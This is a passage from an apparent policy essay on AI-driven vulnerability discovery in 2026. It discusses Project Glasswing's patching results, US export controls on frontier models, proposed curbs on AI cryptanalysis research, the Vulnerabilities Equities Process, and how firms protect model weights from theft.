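By April 2026, China could probably match Mythos Preview's results against many of the targets it chose, and it probably had copied models about half a year behind the best. This supports withholding a model, but only for a limited time. By late 2026, keeping Mythos Preview from China achieved much less, because downloadable models had closed much of the gap.

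### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was meant to use that time to repair software. Anthropic started with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

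Anthropic reported that by May 22 the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws in their own products that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

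By autumn the backlog had grown. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) listed more than 29,000 possible flaws on October 8, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. A month later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the records had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

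VulnCheck, a security company, calculates a fix rate of 0.6 percent by comparing fixes with all findings, most of which nobody had checked or sent to a maintainer, and this makes the project look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the records cover only open-source software, so they omit repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. On November 30, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12 percent. The number of patches nearly tripled between the two counts, which could reflect a burst of repairs or a different way of counting.

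Even at the higher figure, most of the known open-source flaws were still unpatched seven months after the launch. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic asked outsiders to take the details on trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, organisations left out of Glasswing could have found many of the same flaws with models they could already buy.

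The strongest complaint about who was left out was about water utilities and hospitals. In April Krishnan pointed out that the government had announced no way for a town's water authority or a regional hospital network to have its systems scanned with a Mythos-class model. He proposed reserving part of Anthropic's $100 million in credits for such operators and letting CISA distribute them. But he acknowledged that most of these operators couldn't afford the staff to act on the results. They mostly run other companies' software, so they depend on those companies for patches and need help installing them.

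Glasswing therefore helped most where the organisation that found a flaw could also repair it. Anthropic's customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. Alongside the $100 million in credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Because repair was the bottleneck, extra money for maintainers might have done more good than extra scanning.

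### The June 12 export-control order

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

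IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* links the order to national security fears but gives no official explanation. Senator Warner had made his disputed remark about classified systems the day before. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, so the government presumably believed that China and others did not yet have an equivalent.

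Because of the order, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, banks and large companies lost their permissions without warning, as did AISI. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said every nation would now ask what it needed "to achieve sovereignty". The allies still had Mythos Preview, so they lost only the modest improvement that Mythos 5 made on it.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University thought the order was unsustainable. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and she argued that barring foreign nationals from a model would in effect stop the company from doing further research. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, doubted that the ban would work, because hackers were already buying American identities on the black market to access restricted models. IBTimes UK notes that the same administration had allowed sales of advanced AI chips to China,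 which could help Chinese companies build their own models.

Kaiser's objection applies most strongly to a state's own hackers, who can easily get false identities. But a spy who gets in that way still has only an account, which the company can monitor and close. The order could therefore have made foreign use riskier without preventing it. It lasted 19 days, less than a tenth of the seven months by which Chinese models had typically lagged behind American ones. A ban that short could do little to preserve America's lead, but its effect on allies' trust may last much longer.

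### The request to pause work on breaking encryption

The third decision concerns AI companies' unfinished research. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

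It is unclear how fully the companies complied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic had paused such work in October and Google had nearly stopped in November. The Information reported OpenAI's pause on November 30. Anthropic published its lattice attack the same day, so either the work predated Anthropic's pause or the pause did not cover it.

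The NSA was also considering permanent rules, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. The rules would require security clearances for people doing sensitive AI research on cryptography, limit commercial users' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and give the NSA a first look at important findings. The agency had reportedly shown the proposals to the companies.

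On December 8 the NSA replied that it was working with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied trying to slow technological progress. It did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The NSA could believe that a pause protects the research from theft without slowing AI in general, so its denial does not settle whether it asked for one.

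That day Anthropic also imposed its own limits. Its new policy, quoted in Grubbs (2026), *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, forbids customers, even security professionals whom Anthropic has vetted, to use Claude to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography". The company expected the policy to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models. Those sessions could still include a large share of cryptographers' work. Anthropic conceded that the policy might block legitimate work in number theory and the design of new encryption.

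Some industry leaders supported a larger role for the government. Grubbs reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed government authority over sensitive cryptographic research. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers may have to withhold an attack while people replace the affected systems. But she argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from doing the same work. She has a commercial interest in the field because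 she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, makes a similar objection in the headline, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

Goldwasser's argument is most convincing for weaknesses that are cheap to find. Any state could have paid for Anthropic's July results. If Chinese models are six months behind, an American pause of a year could let China find such a weakness first. The argument is less convincing for weaknesses that take enormous computing power to find, because China has much less of it.

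The best argument for a pause is that new discoveries could be stolen. The mathematics of an attack may fit in a few pages, which makes it much easier to steal than a model. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared such a theft by China. Pausing the most dangerous work would delay these discoveries until the companies are better able to protect them. Because this reason applies only until security improves, a short pause is easier to defend than a permanent restriction.

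A broad restriction would also hinder the move to post-quantum cryptography. Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK before anyone relied on the scheme, which is the best time to find one. Anthropic's new limits also cover attacks on post-quantum standards, so outside researchers can no longer use Claude to look for similar problems in the schemes the government wants everyone to adopt. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers will not get.

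The NSA's history makes a compulsory first look harder to accept. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that the agency secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating the random numbers used in encryption keys. NIST withdrew the algorithm after the Snowden leaks. An agency that reads other countries' messages and protects its own country's has mixed motives when it learns of a new weakness, so the rules for what happens next are important.

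### How the US government decides whether to report a flaw

The United States has such rules for flaws that its agencies find or buy, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current version in 2017, when Rob Joyce was its cybersecurity coordinator, as *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. It works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The agency recommends either telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret.
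2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake in the decision has five business days to agree or object.
3. If agencies disagree, their experts have seven business days to discuss the flaw and look for a consensus.
4. If they find none, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. Its members include the departments of the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, as well as the CIA and the Pentagon. The board votes if it cannot agree.
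5. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to discover the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, along with the effect on American companies and on relations with other countries. It can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or giving certain organisations a way to protect themselves without explaining why.

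There are exceptions, notably when an agreement with a foreign partner or a seller forbids disclosure. An agency that buys an exploit may therefore be unable to report the flaw behind it. Soghoian thinks the process is biased. One reason for concern is that the NSA is both the secretariat and a major user of secret flaws, although the defensive departments also have votes.

The process was built for a small number of flaws. The government disclosed 39 through it in 2023, according to the first public report on the process. If an agency used a model to find 1,000 flaws a year and other agencies contested them all, the board would face more than 80 cases at each monthly meeting. Even without an appeal, a contested case can take about eight weeks to reach the maker: two and a half weeks for the first three steps, up to a month for the board to meet, and more than a week to notify them.

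### Whether keeping flaws secret still makes sense

Eight weeks made little difference when secret flaws usually stayed secret for years. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of zero-days in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of them within a year. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that flaws are being rediscovered more often as models improve, but gives no figure.

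If others have a chance $q$ of finding a particular flaw each month, the chance that it stays secret for $n$ months is

$$S(n)=(1-q)^n$$

| Monthly chance that others find the flaw | Still secret after 3 months | Still secret after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (close to the RAND estimate) | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% |
| 30% | 34% | 1% |

A yearly review was reasonable at the old rate. If the rate were 10 percent a month, someone else would probably find the flaw before the board reviewed it again, and the agency might not know. The two higher rates are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable estimate for 2026.

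Anthropic has shortened its disclosure deadlines because flaws may not stay secret. From January 2027 it will give makers 30 days, down from 90, to fix high- and critical-severity flaws before it publishes them, and 45 days to fix the rest. It will allow more time for systems that are slow to update, such as critical infrastructure. For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit remains seven days. The shorter deadlines also put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind.

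For an intelligence agency, AI weakens the case for secrecy in another way. If a model can find a replacement in days, the agency loses less by disclosing any one flaw than it did when an expert needed months to find another. It can then disclose more flaws and still have enough to do its work.

There is still a case for keeping some flaws secret. One might affect software that hardly anyone uses except a foreign military, so leaving it unpatched exposes few people at home. Another might take equipment that rivals lack to exploit, like Hayden's acres of supercomputers. An agency following a terrorist plot may reasonably want to keep its access for a few more weeks. Disclosure can also do harm when the affected devices will never receive a patch, because publishing the flaw alerts attackers without protecting the owners.

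Some flaws are also harder for models to find than others. Neither OpenAI model that Irregular tested solved any of its "Elite" challenges, so the most difficult attacks may stay secret much longer than the average one. An agency could test how easily models find a flaw by running the best available ones on the same code many times. If they found it quickly, rivals with similar models probably would too, and the agency should report it. Keeping the flaw secret would be easier to justify if a thousand runs failed, at least until a better model came out. Reviewing such decisions every month or after each major model release would therefore work better than reviewing them every year.

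### Protecting the model's weights

All of these decisions become harder if a company cannot protect its weights. If a company withholds a model that rivals cannot match, and a state steals the weights, the most dangerous attackers have the model and most defenders do not. That is worse for defenders than an ordinary release. If rivals already have an equal model, they gain much less from stealing this one, but a thief could still pass the weights to criminals or publish them.

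A simple calculation shows how much security affects the time that withholding buys. If a rival would need $L$ months to catch up by itself and has a chance $s$ of stealing the weights each month, the expected number of months before it has the capability is

$$D=\frac{1-(1-s)^L}{s}$$

This counts the month of a theft as protected. With a lag of seven months and a 10 percent chance of theft each month, withholding gives about 5.2 months of protection. With a 30 percent chance, it gives about 3.1 months, less than half the lag. These chances are invented, but RAND's reported assessment of the companies' security suggests that a determined state's real chance of theft is not negligible.

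One defence against theft is for a company to limit how much data can leave the servers that hold a model's weights, since the weights are large and the answers customers receive are small. If the weights filled two terabytes, a thief with a 100-megabit connection could copy them in about 44 hours. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 200 days, during which someone might notice. The limit would not stop an employee who could remove a drive, so the company would also have to restrict who can reach the machines and require more than one person to approve a copy.

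A company can give many more defenders access without weakening this protection if it keeps the weights in a few well-guarded places. Glasswing's partners, for example, used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, without receiving the weights. Each additional provider that holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another target, but a hospital that joins an existing service as a customer does not. The company still has to watch for stolen accounts and distillation.

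State help with security could be useful, since few private companies have experience defending themselves against a foreign intelligence service. The NSA has that experience, and it says the purpose of its work with the AI companies is to protect them from spies. But the access an agency needs to protect the weights may also let it influence the companies' research or use their models for its own operations. A published agreement could limit the agency's work to security and let the company's independent assessors check that the agency complied.
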